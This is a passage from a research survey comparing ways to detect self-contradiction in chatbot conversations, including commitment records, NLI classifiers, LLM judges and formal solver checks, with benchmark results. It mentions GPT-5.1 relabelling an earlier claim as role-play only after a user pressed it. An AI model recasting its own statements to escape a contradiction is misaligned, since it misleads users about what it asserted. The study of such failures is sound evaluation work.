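| The 50 most similar facts, old or current | 0.46–0.95 | 0.04–0.13 |
| The 50 most similar current facts | 0.93–0.98 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Current facts, found by following links between them | 0.94–0.98 | 0.64–0.74 |

Judging by the control in the middle row, removing outdated facts accounts for nearly all of the gain on single-hop questions. Most of the multi-hop gain comes from following links, but these run from a person to a sport, for example, and from the sport to the country that invented it, rather than from a claim to the reasons for believing it. The results are therefore good evidence for labelling which facts are current, but they provide little evidence about storing reasons.

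The multi-hop scores may understate how well the method works, because some of the benchmark's answers seem to be out of date. For 61 of its 400 multi-hop questions, the researchers could reach the official answer only by using a fact that the series had already replaced.

A separate test does involve reasons. It uses 64 scenarios from medical and financial case files, and the task in each is to identify which steps of an argument fail if one step is withdrawn. Given the correct links between steps, the program found the complete set in all 64 scenarios when it followed the links all the way, but in only 13 when it looked just one link back. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read just the relevant chain, and 61 when it read the whole case outline of about 51,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). So the links are useful, but once they have been written down correctly,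 a language model can follow them almost as well as the program. The program needs much less computation, taking less than a microsecond per query even after 2,000 turns.

In a third test, models re-evaluated a conclusion after each of seven edits to its premises. GPT-4o answered correctly after every edit in 16% of scenarios when it read the raw text, 24% with retrieval and 35% with the verifier. The smallest model gained more on average, and with the verifier it beat GPT-4o reading the raw text. These are large improvements, but even the best combination made at least one mistake in about two-thirds of the scenarios.

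The test closest to chatbot use had 20 long conversations on open topics, with GPT-4o as the Interpreter. When every premise of an answer still stood, there was no meaningful difference between the verifier (0.347) and retrieval (0.353). When the conversation had revised a premise, the verifier scored 0.249 and retrieval scored 0.202, a gain that was statistically significant for three of the five models. This is the pattern to expect if the fourth view is right, since a record of changes should help only when a premise has been revised.

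However, these tests all reward a program for replacing old values, and don't measure whether it can recognise a real retraction. A contradiction detector must spot each replacement and check whether the speaker admitted it. In the open conversations, the Interpreter retired an earlier statement whenever a later one gave a new value for the same thing, except that the assistant could not overrule the user. With that procedure, the model's "open" would retire its own "closed". The answers would stay up to date, but the Interpreter would record the self-contradiction as a routine revision.

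### Who fills in the map

The verifier's guarantees apply only to the map, not to the language model that fills it in. On the benchmark with seven edits, the Interpreter caught 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that removed a relevant premise, but those edits were explicit. Four models also labelled each turn of a scripted 13-turn conversation in which three engineers trace a system failure, first blaming a shared database and later realising that they had cause and effect reversed. *Grounded Continuation* scores the labels with F1, which again has a maximum of 1. With full definitions and a summary of the current map, the scores were 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B.

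The errors matter most at the four turns where a claim's status changed or someone introduced a new possibility. Claude Sonnet 4 got the full set of labels right at those turns only 30% of the time, and GPT-4o 50%. One short script is a small sample. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. But a single missed "revise" label leaves the old claim, and every claim that depends on it, listed as accepted.

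Other recent systems depend on a model in the same way. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has a model extract justifications from dialogue while it sees only part of the stored memory, so it could miss a reason in the rest. *TRACE* (2026) uses one step to propose dependencies broadly and another to check them. For example, a later conversation about train travel shouldn't cancel an itinerary, but a change of destination can cancel a recommendation for the old destination. A model performs both steps, and the paper acknowledges that they may miss some implicit dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgments can cause unnecessary revisions as well as missed ones.

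In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) measured how often a model's stated reasons are right. Claude Sonnet built a database from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of which had been retracted by their journals. For each item, it also listed alternative bundles of evidence, each supposedly enough to support the item on its own. Choudhary then removed some of the evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from what was left. One set of removals followed the real retractions, and another took out every statement that used a particular kind of relation.

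When an item's only claim was that two names refer to the same thing, predictions based on the listed reasons were right in 68% of cases for the retractions and 85% for the other removals. For summaries of several sentences, they were right only about a third of the time. In every mistake on the summaries, the listed reasons implied that a summary should stay when the model would no longer have written it. In a conversation, this would mean keeping advice after the basis for it was gone.

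Much of the problem came from storing one list of reasons for a whole summary, so that evidence for one sentence kept all the others in the record. When Choudhary had the model give reasons for each sentence separately, the reasons were right in 100% and 88% of cases. A developer should therefore attach reasons to "The museum is closed on Mondays" and "There is a café in it" separately, rather than to the model's whole answer.

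It also seems important to store the reasons when the model first makes the claim, because rebuilding the whole record from the remaining text after each retraction can introduce unrelated changes. When Choudhary built the database twice from the same 300 abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items, almost five times as many as changed when the retracted abstracts were left out. With a pipeline that variable, a developer who compared the records from before and after a retraction would mostly see differences that the retraction didn't cause.

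## Fifth view: no separate record, only the transcript

The first four views all require translating English into worlds, boxes, commitments or reasons before a program can check anything. On the fifth view, a developer should skip the translation and have a model look for contradictions in the transcript itself.

The transcript contains every word that either party wrote, in order. A record made from it usually contains less, because whoever builds the record has to settle questions that the conversation leaves open. On the third view, for example, a program has to classify "I thought the museum was open on Mondays" as acceptance, an objection or a report of an old belief. If it chooses wrongly, every later check relies on that mistake. Someone reading the transcript can leave the question open and still notice that the model has contradicted its first answer.

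Splitting a conversation into claims can also hide a contradiction. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that breaks each reply into short claims and checks them against claims from earlier turns. In one case, one claim said that "the assistant's brother" lived outside town and another said that he lived in the city. The two claims are compatible on their own, because the assistant might have two brothers, but they clearly clashed in the conversation. All five models tested detected contradictions better when they could also read the dialogue.

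Supporters of this view can add that language models now read text well. Drożdż and Heilbron found that models from 2024 tracked moved objects better than people did, without anyone building them a list of the objects.

Under this view, a program can either use a small classifier to compare pairs of utterances or give a language model the whole conversation and ask whether it contains a contradiction.

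### Comparing utterances in pairs

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text is entailed by another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) applied it to chatbots that contradicted themselves, for example by claiming to be a lawyer and then a doctor. This required them to assume that every contradiction is between two sentences.

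To build the Dialogue NLI dataset, annotators summarised sentences as triples such as (i, have_pet, dog). Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. If one triple had "like" where the other had "dislike", or "short" where the other had "tall", the sentences counted as a contradiction. This produced 310,110 training pairs. The best classifier labelled 88% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 46% for one trained on image captions.

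A classifier that received the triples instead of the sentences was right more than 99% of the time. The labels came from the triples, so this result mainly shows that the hard part is converting sentences into triples. It gives little support for translating conversations into claims.

Welleck and colleagues then used their classifier to penalise candidate replies that contradicted a chatbot's description of its character. In conversations with people, the estimated share of contradictory replies fell from 25% to 16%, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

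Their definition of contradiction was loose, covering any two utterances "not likely to be said by the same persona", such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. Someone could truthfully say both, perhaps because a friend is playing. A museum chatbot needs a stricter standard, because its users care whether its claims can all be true.

In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) moved from isolated sentences to conversations. They asked people to continue existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had written earlier. Their dataset, DECODE, contains 17,713 such dialogues and an equal number of consistent ones.

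The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa in two ways. One version read all the earlier messages joined together, followed by the last one. The other compared the last message, $u_n$, with each earlier message by the same speaker and kept the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

Here $S$ is the set of that speaker's earlier messages, and $f$ is the classifier's estimated probability that two messages contradict each other. The table shows how often each version was right.

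| Test | Pairs | Whole text |
|---|---|---|
| New dialogues of the same kind as the training data | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| Unfamiliar chats between people and chatbots | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Dialogues with the contradicted turns deleted | 78.4% | 34.4% |

The whole-text version did better than the pairwise version on familiar material but much worse on chatbot conversations. The last row suggests why. With the contradicted turns deleted, no contradiction remained, yet the whole-text version still reported one about two-thirds of the time. It had apparently learned what the last message of a contradictory dialogue tends to look like. The pairwise version made the same mistake in only about a fifth of cases, and it also shows a developer which earlier message triggered the warning.

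Unlike real use, the chatbot test contained equal numbers of contradictory and consistent dialogues. In the raw chats it was drawn from, only 381 of 8,933 utterances were contradictions. The pairwise version found 74% of them, but just 24% of its warnings were correct.

Nie and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among candidate replies from the chatbot BlenderBot. With one method of generating candidates, the share of replies that the classifier flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. A developer who uses a detector to select replies therefore needs some other way to measure whether the replies have improved.

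### Why the user's turns matter

The pairwise method leaves out the other speaker's messages. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss cases where a pronoun refers to something the other person introduced, and "You're right, it is" is such a case. The classifier would compare that reply with the model's first answer, but only the user's message mentions the museum being open on Mondays.

*CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the opposite error. A user asks whether a chatbot likes noodles, and it replies that it loves rice. The user asks, "Don't you like noodles?" and the chatbot answers only "dislike". A program that saw only the two replies might wrongly detect a contradiction about rice. In another example, the user asks which animals the chatbot likes, and it replies "Dogs, cats" but later says that it dislikes cats. These replies contradict each other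 only when read with the user's question.

Their dataset has 11,660 Chinese conversations, each with two turns by the user and two by a chatbot. RoBERTa was right in 75.7% of cases when it was given only the chatbot's two replies and 78.6% when it was given the whole conversation. The best method, at 80.4%, used three classifiers in sequence, each given only the turns it needed. The first checked for a contradiction inside the latest reply, the second for signs that the chatbot had confused its role with the user's, and the third for a contradiction with the conversation history.

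This is consistent with the result from DECODE. The training and test conversations in CDConv came from the same collection, and in DECODE the whole-text version also did better on material like its training data. Together, the two studies suggest that the user's turns contain information a detector needs, but that small models trained on whole conversations may rely on the wrong features.

Many of the classifiers' remaining errors were on cases that required knowledge or arithmetic. In one, a chatbot said it worked two or three hours a day and then gave its hours as 8:30 am to 6:30 pm, and the classifiers missed the contradiction. The classifiers were also poor at finding contradictions within a single reply, where the best method had an F1 of only 33 out of 100. In the museum conversation, the contradiction about the café is within the model's first answer, so a program that compared only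 separate turns would miss it.

### Contradictions that chatbots produce themselves

People wrote the contradictions in DECODE's training data on purpose, and chatbots may make different ones. For *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) therefore collected 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies from eight chatbots. A classifier trained on DECODE correctly labeled about 95% of human-written examples but only 54% to 66% of the chatbots' replies, where guessing would give 50%. Training on replies from chatbots other than the one being tested raised this to between 69% and 80%.

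Part of that drop probably comes from how the researchers gathered the replies. To find contradictions efficiently, they had each chatbot produce many candidates and kept one that DECODE's own detector rated as likely contradictory. So even the consistent replies in the test were ones that a detector of this kind had rated as likely contradictory. On the chatbot conversations Nie and colleagues had collected, the gap was much smaller (75% against 79%), and a classifier trained on all of DECODE did best, at 83%.

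The collection also shows how often people disagree about what counts as a contradiction. When at least one of three annotators saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 78.4% of human-written cases but only 30.4% of the chatbots' cases. In one example, a speaker reports a promising interview that day. Asked what made it so good, the chatbot playing that speaker replies that "they called me back to set up an interview". The reply contradicts the report only if both refer to the same interview. The second view would make this question explicit, as whether the two mentions share a discourse referent, whereas a classifier only returns a score.

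### Three claims that clash only together

Better training data can't fix the assumption that every contradiction lies in a pair. The first view showed this with a background rule about cafés, but the same thing happens when the model asserts the rule itself. Suppose that over three separate turns it outputs:

- The museum is closed on Mondays.
- Its café opens only when the museum does.
- The café opens every day.

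These can't all be true, but any two of them can.

| The two claims | How both could be true |
|---|---|
| Museum closed on Mondays; café opens only with the museum | The café is closed on Mondays too |
| Museum closed on Mondays; café opens every day | The café opens without the museum |
| Café opens only with the museum; café opens every day | The museum opens every day |

A perfect pairwise classifier would find no contradiction in any row, so even the highest score would be low. Welleck and colleagues knew about this limit and excluded relationships that take more than two sentences to express. A program that compares whole turns can sometimes avoid the limit by luck. If the model makes the first two claims in one answer and the third in another, a single comparison includes all three.

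There are also many pairs to compare. A conversation with $n$ claims has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 200 claims make 19,900. Checking every group of three as well would add 1,313,400 comparisons, and some contradictions only appear when four or more claims are taken together. A program can spread the pairwise comparisons over the conversation by comparing each new claim only with earlier ones, which takes 199 comparisons for the 200th claim.

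False alarms accumulate too, because a single high score triggers a warning. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs and its errors are independent. If it compares a harmless 200th claim with the 199 earlier ones, the chance that it flags the claim is $1 - 0.99^{199}$, or about 86%. A developer could compare only claims on the same topic, but the program might then skip a relevant pair that has hardly any words in common, such as "The guards have Mondays off" and "You can visit any day."

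### Asking a model to judge the whole conversation

A judge, a language model instructed to assess a conversation, doesn't have to choose pairs of claims in advance. It can combine three claims, use the user's words to interpret "You're right, it is", and supply the premise that a café inside a closed museum is normally closed. But it isn't guaranteed to consider every relevant combination.

Early open models were bad at detecting contradictions without extra training. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write 6,130 short contradictory dialogues, each with an explanation of the contradiction, and added a similar number of consistent ones from two older datasets. Before training on these dialogues, Llama 2 7B classified about 34% of them correctly. Llama 3 8B reached 50%, mostly because it labelled nearly all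 of them contradictory. After training, the models reached 95% to 97%, but they could have done well partly by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style, since the consistent dialogues came from other sources.

More recent judges need no such training. Lewis and colleagues tested GPT-5, which is no longer among the leading models, on 500 of Sato and colleagues' dialogues. Half were contradictory, and GPT-5 judged 89.4% of the 500 correctly. The classifiers that Sato and colleagues trained for the task were right 69% to 80% of the time, though on different samples. Developers therefore have little reason to collect tens of thousands of labelled pairs for accuracy alone, and RoBERTa's trouble with whole conversations is no longer a good argument against giving a judge the whole conversation. Model size still matters, however. On the same 500 dialogues, Llama 3.1 8B caught 94% of the contradictions,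 but only 52% of its warnings were correct.

Researchers now often use judges where they once used classifiers. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a judge because trained classifiers may miss subtle contradictions, although the judge compares only one utterance with one reference text at a time. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, uses GPT-5 to check whether a response is consistent with the spoken conversation. Giving the judge the history seems to help. In *SKG-Eval* (2026), GPT-4o had an average F1 of 60.4 out of 100 with the history and 47.8 when it judged turn by turn, but the test had only six specially written conversations.

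Even a good judge would raise many false alarms if contradictions were rare. GPT-5 caught about 87% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the consistent dialogues. In the chats that Nie and colleagues collected, about 4% of utterances were contradictions. If GPT-5's rates held there, 1,000 utterances would produce about 37 correct warnings and 77 false ones. The real share of false warnings may be lower, since Sato and colleagues selected replies that looked suspicious.

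### What a judge doesn't provide

A judge can give different verdicts on the same conversation, and *RankJudge* (2026) warns that judges can be sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. A solver always gives the same answer for the same formulas. This only partly favors separate records, because a language model usually writes the formulas and may write different ones next time. But a developer can save both sets of formulas and compare them, whereas two conflicting verdicts from a judge may give no indication of what changed.

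A bare verdict also doesn't identify the claims that clash. The developer can ask the judge for them, much as the prompt in *RankJudge* asks for the faulty round and the type of problem. But the answer may be wrong even when the verdict is right. In one of Wen and colleagues' dialogues, a chatbot recommends some spicy dishes, says that it can't handle even mildly spicy food, and later claims to eat spicy food almost every day. Llama 2 7B correctly reported a contradiction but attributed it to the recommendation, which is compatible with disliking spicy food. In Wen and colleagues' tests, that model's explanations were satisfactory in about 32% of cases before training and 87% after.

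Supporters of the fifth view can reply that when the judge names two messages as contradictory, a person can quickly check by rereading them. That works when the judge names the right messages, or ones that obviously don't clash. It works less well for the three claims about the café, because any two of them would look compatible, so a developer might dismiss a correct warning.

The judge's standard of contradiction is harder to check. A developer can put a definition in the prompt, such as the logical one that Luo and colleagues used, but can't confirm that the judge applied it to a given reply. Sato and colleagues' annotators also often disagreed, so a strict definition may be sharper than ordinary readers' judgments. Still, a developer can correct a written rule. If a museum's café turns out to have its own street door, a developer who keeps a record can delete the rule that cafés close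 with their museums and rerun the check, whereas a judge may have relied on the same rule without its output showing this.

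## Can ordinary sentences be turned into claims a program can check?

As supporters of the fifth view point out, a separate record is only as accurate as the translation of sentences into it. The most encouraging results come from a test whose designers had done much of that translation in advance, so the results show what a program can do with claims that are already in a clear form.

### When the claims come ready-made

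*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, by Rohit Kumar Salla and colleagues, gives a model a case file, which is a list of premises about something like a schedule or an access policy. The model then answers about five related questions. Each question concerns one statement, and the model must answer that the premises entail it, contradict it or leave it unknown. Write $P$ for the premises and $\chi_i$ for the statement in question $i$. The first section outlined the solver check. In full, the program takes up to four steps after each answer:

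1. It prompts the model to restate the answer as a formula $\psi_i$. "Entailed" becomes $\chi_i$, "contradicted" becomes $\neg\chi_i$, and "unknown" adds nothing.
2. It adds the formula to the store, which after $t$ answers is $B_t = P \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_t$, and a solver tests whether everything in the store can be true together.
3. If not, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a group of answers that can't all be true given the premises.
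4. The model sees the core and proposes a repair, such as changing its latest answer to "unknown" or withdrawing an earlier one. The program prefers repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier answers. After two failed attempts, it drops the new claim and records "unknown".

Suppose the café rule is a premise, and the model has answered "entailed" for "The museum is closed on Mondays", "The café is inside the museum" and "The café opens every day". The core would contain those three answers but none about ticket prices. The repair step favours earlier claims, so it has the same drawback as returning to a saved context in the first view.

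The researchers built 390 case files in four domains: relations between things (120), schedules (100), policies (80) and cases with missing information (90). In their headline result, which covers only DeepSeek-R1, the share of answer sets that were fully consistent rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The average for the five models that went through every test rose from 0.52 to 0.91.

| How DeepSeek-R1 answered | Answers correct | Sets fully consistent |
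|---|---|---|
| Directly | 80% | 56% |
| By majority vote over 20 attempts | 86% | 63% |
| With the solver check | 82% | 88% |
| With the check and repair | 85% | 94% |

Voting produced the most accurate answers but left more than a third of the sets inconsistent, because each vote covered only one question. The solver's advantage in the last column is less surprising, since the program works directly on what that column measures. The share of "unknown" answers stayed at about 17–19%, so the consistency scores don't come from always answering "unknown", which would give a model a perfect score.

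The bigger reservation for a chatbot developer is that the test supplied much of the information needed to extract the claims. Each question isolated one statement, the three permitted answers determined whether to negate it, and every case file came with a formal version. Even with this help, extraction was only about 91–95% accurate. That figure is rough because the paper describes a sample of 100 cases but reports counts that add up to 160. In the museum conversation, nobody has picked out the statements or fixed their formal meaning.

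### Which sentences the model stands behind

A user might ask the chatbot to draft a door notice that reads "Closed Mondays", or to write a story about a museum that never closes. Neither request should add a claim about the real museum to the record. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models applies honesty norms to sincere assertions, but not to things like brainstorming, one-sided essays written on request, or role-play that the user started.

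The last condition is useful because it depends on what came before the claim. In the Hangman game from the first section, GPT-5.1 described its claim to have a word as role-play only after the player pressed it. If a program accepted this kind of relabelling, a model could explain away any contradiction. Under the last condition, the claim stays on the record unless the user set up the pretence before the model made it.

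A program shouldn't discard sentences that aren't sincere, though. If a draft notice announces both "Closed Mondays" and "Monday tours at ten", the user would want to know about the contradiction. The nested boxes of the second view suit this case because a program can check the draft's claims against each other without adding them to the main box. But if the model follows the draft with "That matches your current hours", it has sincerely claimed that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the program has to copy that claim from the draft into the main box.

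The labelling tests described earlier give little evidence of how often a program would get this right. For example, the runtime verifier's reading errors came from a script in which engineers discuss a real fault and mean what they say.

### The same fact under different names

Suppose a program translates the model's first answer as $\text{ClosedMondays}(m)$ and its last as $\text{Open}(m, \text{monday})$. Each translation is reasonable, but a solver treats the two predicates as unrelated and finds no conflict.

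Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, divide translation into two jobs: choosing a vocabulary of predicates and names, and writing a formula with it. They tested only the second. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, show how much trouble choosing the vocabulary can cause. They had GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B translate 150 sentences from FOLIO, a benchmark of short stories with logical translations written by experts. When the models chose their own vocabulary, 71–78% of the translations used predicates that differed from the reference, and an automatic matching step resolved only 59–65% of the differing symbols. When GPT-4.1 received the reference vocabulary, every predicate matched.

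A different name isn't necessarily a mistake in a single sentence. Suo and Emami confirmed only 29 errors in 434 translations, 14 of them in vocabulary, although an expert checked only 121 of the translations, including all those a screening model had flagged. Names matter much more when a program compares turns, so a developer should give the translator the record's existing vocabulary each time and let it add a predicate only when none fits. This seems manageable for a museum's opening hours and prices, but much harder for a chatbot that will discuss anything.

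### How accurate is the translation?

Published figures for translating English into logic run from 23% to 99%, largely because they measure different things. The highest comes from *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), where a human expert judged 207 of 209 translations correct. The sentences were premises and conclusions from arguments that a system had already reconstructed, so they were probably much tidier than ordinary talk.

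The lowest figure comes from *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026), in which three small models translated long sentences built to be difficult. Only 23.1% of the translations matched the reference, and about 43% weren't well-formed formulas. On three simpler benchmarks, the same models matched the reference 66–74% of the time.

Between these extremes, Brunello and colleagues supplied the vocabulary and found that o3-mini, a model from early 2025, correctly translated 94% of sentences from university logic exercises and 80% of those from FOLIO. Errors in FOLIO's own answers explain part of that gap. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by several of the same researchers, found wrong formulas in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO entries and in 42% of 100 entries from MALLS, a collection generated by GPT-4. Some FOLIO entries are whole stories, so if each faulty entry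 contains one bad sentence, the error rate per sentence is about 18%.

Correcting the reference formulas raised the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B from 51% to 74% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. So errors in the reference translations had made models seem worse at translating sentences into logic than they are.

Small error rates add up over a conversation. If a chatbot makes 36 claims and a program translates each correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, the chance that the whole record is right is $0.94^{36}$, or about 11%. At 99% accuracy, it is about 70%. Many errors would be harmless because they would affect claims that never bear on a contradiction.

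A program can also check translations before using them. Clark and Katz's system uses a hand-built grammar of English to find the readings a sentence allows, converts those it can into logic, and uses a solver to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. It agreed with the reference verdict on at least 99.7% of the models' translations. By contrast, when Qwen2.5-7B judged formulas for the long sentences, it accepted 98.8% of the correct ones but rejected only half of the faulty ones.

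The strict version of the system answered a reasoning problem only if it could certify every sentence in the problem. All its answers were right, but it answered only 26%, 70% and 57% of the problems in three benchmarks. The system also covers only a limited part of English, and its conversion rules must be adapted to each domain. A museum chatbot with this check would keep a reliable record of its commitments, but many of them would be missing.

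### What a sentence leaves open

The grammar check also accepted formulas that translate "Some A is not P" as "No A is P", a reading the grammar allows but speakers rarely intend. A system that relied on this check could therefore record "Some rooms are not open" as "No room is open".

Many sentences have more than one defensible reading. In their audit, Brunello and colleagues counted a sentence as ambiguous if more than one formula was defensible even with a fixed vocabulary. This applied to 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries. The two reviewers initially disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous in 10% of cases for FOLIO and 13% for MALLS.

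One of their categories is "if", which sometimes suggests "only if". Suppose the museum chatbot outputs "Entry is free if you're under 18" and later "Entry is free for over-65s". These are consistent when read literally, but contradictory if the first means that *only* under-18s enter free. Suo and Emami found a translation that made this mistake, turning "if" into "if and only if".

General statements are also hard to translate. "The museum is closed on Mondays" doesn't normally exclude a special opening on a public holiday, so translating it as "closed on every Monday" would produce false alarms. Veltman's rules for what is normally the case fit such statements better. A translation can also be too weak. Brunello and colleagues report that the MALLS guidelines allowed annotators to translate "A turtle has a shell and can swim" as a claim that at least one such turtle exists. If a program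 translated "A ticket includes the audio guide" that way, the claim would be true even if only one ticket included the guide.

A program can keep several readings of a sentence instead of choosing one. It can report a contradiction when the claims clash on every combination of readings, and ask for clarification when they clash on only some. Under the second view, the two candidates for "it" were handled this way. But ten sentences with two readings each produce 1,024 combinations, so a developer would want to expand only the claims involved in a possible clash.

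Vague words need different treatment, because no list of readings will settle whether a 20-minute walk counts as "near the station". *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) leaves such phrases as text. For a rule that removes posts that are both hateful and an immediate threat, a language model judges whether a post meets each condition, and a solver enforces the requirement that it meet both. The paper reports better accuracy on content moderation and legal tasks. In the museum record, a model could judge "near" this way. Its standard would be as hard to inspect as that of the judge in the fifth view, but the developer would know which word depended on it.

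Words like "today" are easier. The record already has to track time, as explained under the second view, so the program only needs to add the date of each message.

### Entries for hedges and hints

Other sentences are clear enough but don't fully commit the speaker to the claim a reader takes away. A record with only one kind of entry would either miss these claims or overstate the speaker's commitment to them. The table shows one way to store them, and what would follow if the model later output "The museum is open on Mondays".

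| Earlier sentence | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum is closed on Mondays." | A claim | Contradiction |
| "The museum is probably closed on Mondays." | A claim marked as likely | Change of confidence |
| "The museum might be closed on Mondays." | A possibility left open | No conflict |
| "The museum is open from Tuesday to Sunday." | A claim about six days, and a suggestion about Monday | Conflict with the suggestion only |
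| "The website lists Monday as closed." | A claim about the website, and a suggestion about the museum | Conflict with the suggestion only |

The suggestions in the last two rows are implicatures, like the professor's hint about the student in the third view. A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, as in "It's open from Tuesday to Sunday, and on Mondays in summer". A program should therefore delete a suggestion when the model cancels it, and otherwise give only a mild warning. The warning is still useful because the user who stayed at home on Monday has missed a visit.

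Recognising hedges by their wording is unreliable. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes expressions that limit a claim from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but leaves the claim unchanged. The study compared 150 human essays with 75 by language models and found performed hesitancy twice as dense in the models' essays. The models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have inflated the difference, and chatbots may hedge differently from essayists. The distinction still matters for a record of commitments. "Opening hours can be a complicated subject, but the museum is closed on Mondays" commits the model to the Monday closure, and a program that treated "can be" as a hedge on the whole sentence would miss that commitment.

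### Supplying what nobody said

Even a perfect translation leaves out unstated background, such as the café rule. Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by stating the premises. In FOLIO, Brunello and colleagues found that the official answer differed from the one a solver derived in 18% of cases. Faulty formulas explained most of these, but in about 2% the conclusion needed background knowledge that the text didn't state. Ordinary conversations presumably need such knowledge far more often.

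A language model can easily propose such rules, but when asked for a premise that would make two claims contradict each other, it can probably find one for almost any pair. It seems safer to have the model list general rules about museums and cafés before it sees the suspect claims. The program should mark each rule as a default and include it in any warning that depends on it. A museum employee who reads "contradiction, assuming the café has no street door" can then tell at once whether the warning applies.

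### Is formal skill the obstacle?

Language models now write very large proofs in languages such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. A model that can do this should have little trouble writing a correct formula about opening hours. Most of the models in the studies above are much weaker, so poor results from Qwen2.5-7B are a bad reason to give up on formal records.

But a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement matches what someone meant in English. Mathematicians also agree on definitions before they start, whereas nobody in the museum conversation has defined "open", and a user may not care whether it covers a day when visitors can enter only the garden.

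The evidence suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from what sentences leave unspecified. Supplying a vocabulary removed the mismatched predicates in Suo and Emami's test. Gemma's accuracy was 74% on all the corrected FOLIO entries and 83% on the unambiguous ones. It still got 17% wrong with the vocabulary supplied and the known ambiguities excluded, so its skill with formal logic was also a limit. The strongest current models may have overcome this limit, but their success with proofs doesn't establish that.

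An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would take ordinary chatbot conversations, some with contradictions, and have several people write down what the chatbot had committed itself to. A leading model would then translate the conversations into claims a solver can check, first from the raw text alone and then with help added one piece at a time: which sentences were sincere, which vocabulary to use, which readings the people had chosen and which background rules they had assumed. At each stage, the researchers would compare the solver's verdicts with the people's.

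If the verdicts were still wrong with all that help, the obstacle would be a lack of formal skill. If they became accurate only once the model had the people's readings and background rules, the obstacle would be what the sentences leave open. If they were accurate from the raw text alone, developers could build formal records for ordinary conversations now. The comparison would work only where the people agreed on the claims. The next section covers how often annotators agree.

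## Does a separate record catch more contradictions than the transcript alone?

The experiment proposed at the end of the last section needs people to agree on what a chatbot has claimed. Lewis and colleagues provide some evidence that people can do this. They gave three linguistics students 227 chatbot turns from 140 conversations, with a list of claims that a language model had extracted from each turn. The students could add, edit or delete claims, and then labelled how each claim related to a reference document. Their lists of claims were similar, with an average F1 of 0.86 between pairs of students. For claims that appeared on more than one list, Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

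This alpha is high, but the students all started from the same machine-written list, which probably made their own lists more alike. Only 8 of the 888 claims ended up labeled "contradicted", so the alpha mostly reflects agreement on other labels. Sato and colleagues' annotators, who judged contradictions directly, disagreed much more often.

### How VISTA builds its record

Lewis and colleagues used these labels to evaluate VISTA, their system for checking a chatbot's claims against a reference document and against its earlier claims. VISTA processes each turn in four steps, with a language model doing the first three:

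1. The model splits the turn into separate claims and replaces pronouns with names or descriptions. It must also list presuppositions, so "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" produces a claim about embroidery as well as one about what the speaker knew.
2. It labels a claim "verified" if the document or the stored claims support it, and "unverifiable" otherwise.
3. It sorts the unverifiable claims into those that the evidence contradicts, those that lack evidence, those that are out of scope (such as opinions and personal experiences) and abstentions (such as "I don't know").
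4. The program stores the verified and out-of-scope claims and leaves out the rest.

Because of the last step, VISTA's store is not a list of commitments in the sense of the third view. Suppose the museum chatbot has no reference document. Nothing supports its claim "The museum is closed on Mondays", so VISTA doesn't store it. When the chatbot later outputs "The museum is open on Mondays", the store contains nothing that conflicts with it. This policy makes sense for a fact-checker, since an unsupported claim shouldn't count as evidence for later ones. But a contradiction detector has to store the model's claims whether or not anyone can confirm them.

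A developer can give VISTA background knowledge before the conversation starts, such as what a virtual museum guide should know. But in Lewis and colleagues' tests, the store started empty.

### The contradiction test

Lewis and colleagues ran five models on 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues. The fifth view's figures for GPT-5 as a judge come from this test, and the table gives the F1 scores out of 100. In the "claims only" version, the model could read the dialogue while extracting claims but not while checking them.

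| Model | Claims only | Claims and dialogue | Claims and dialogue, nothing stored from earlier turns | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
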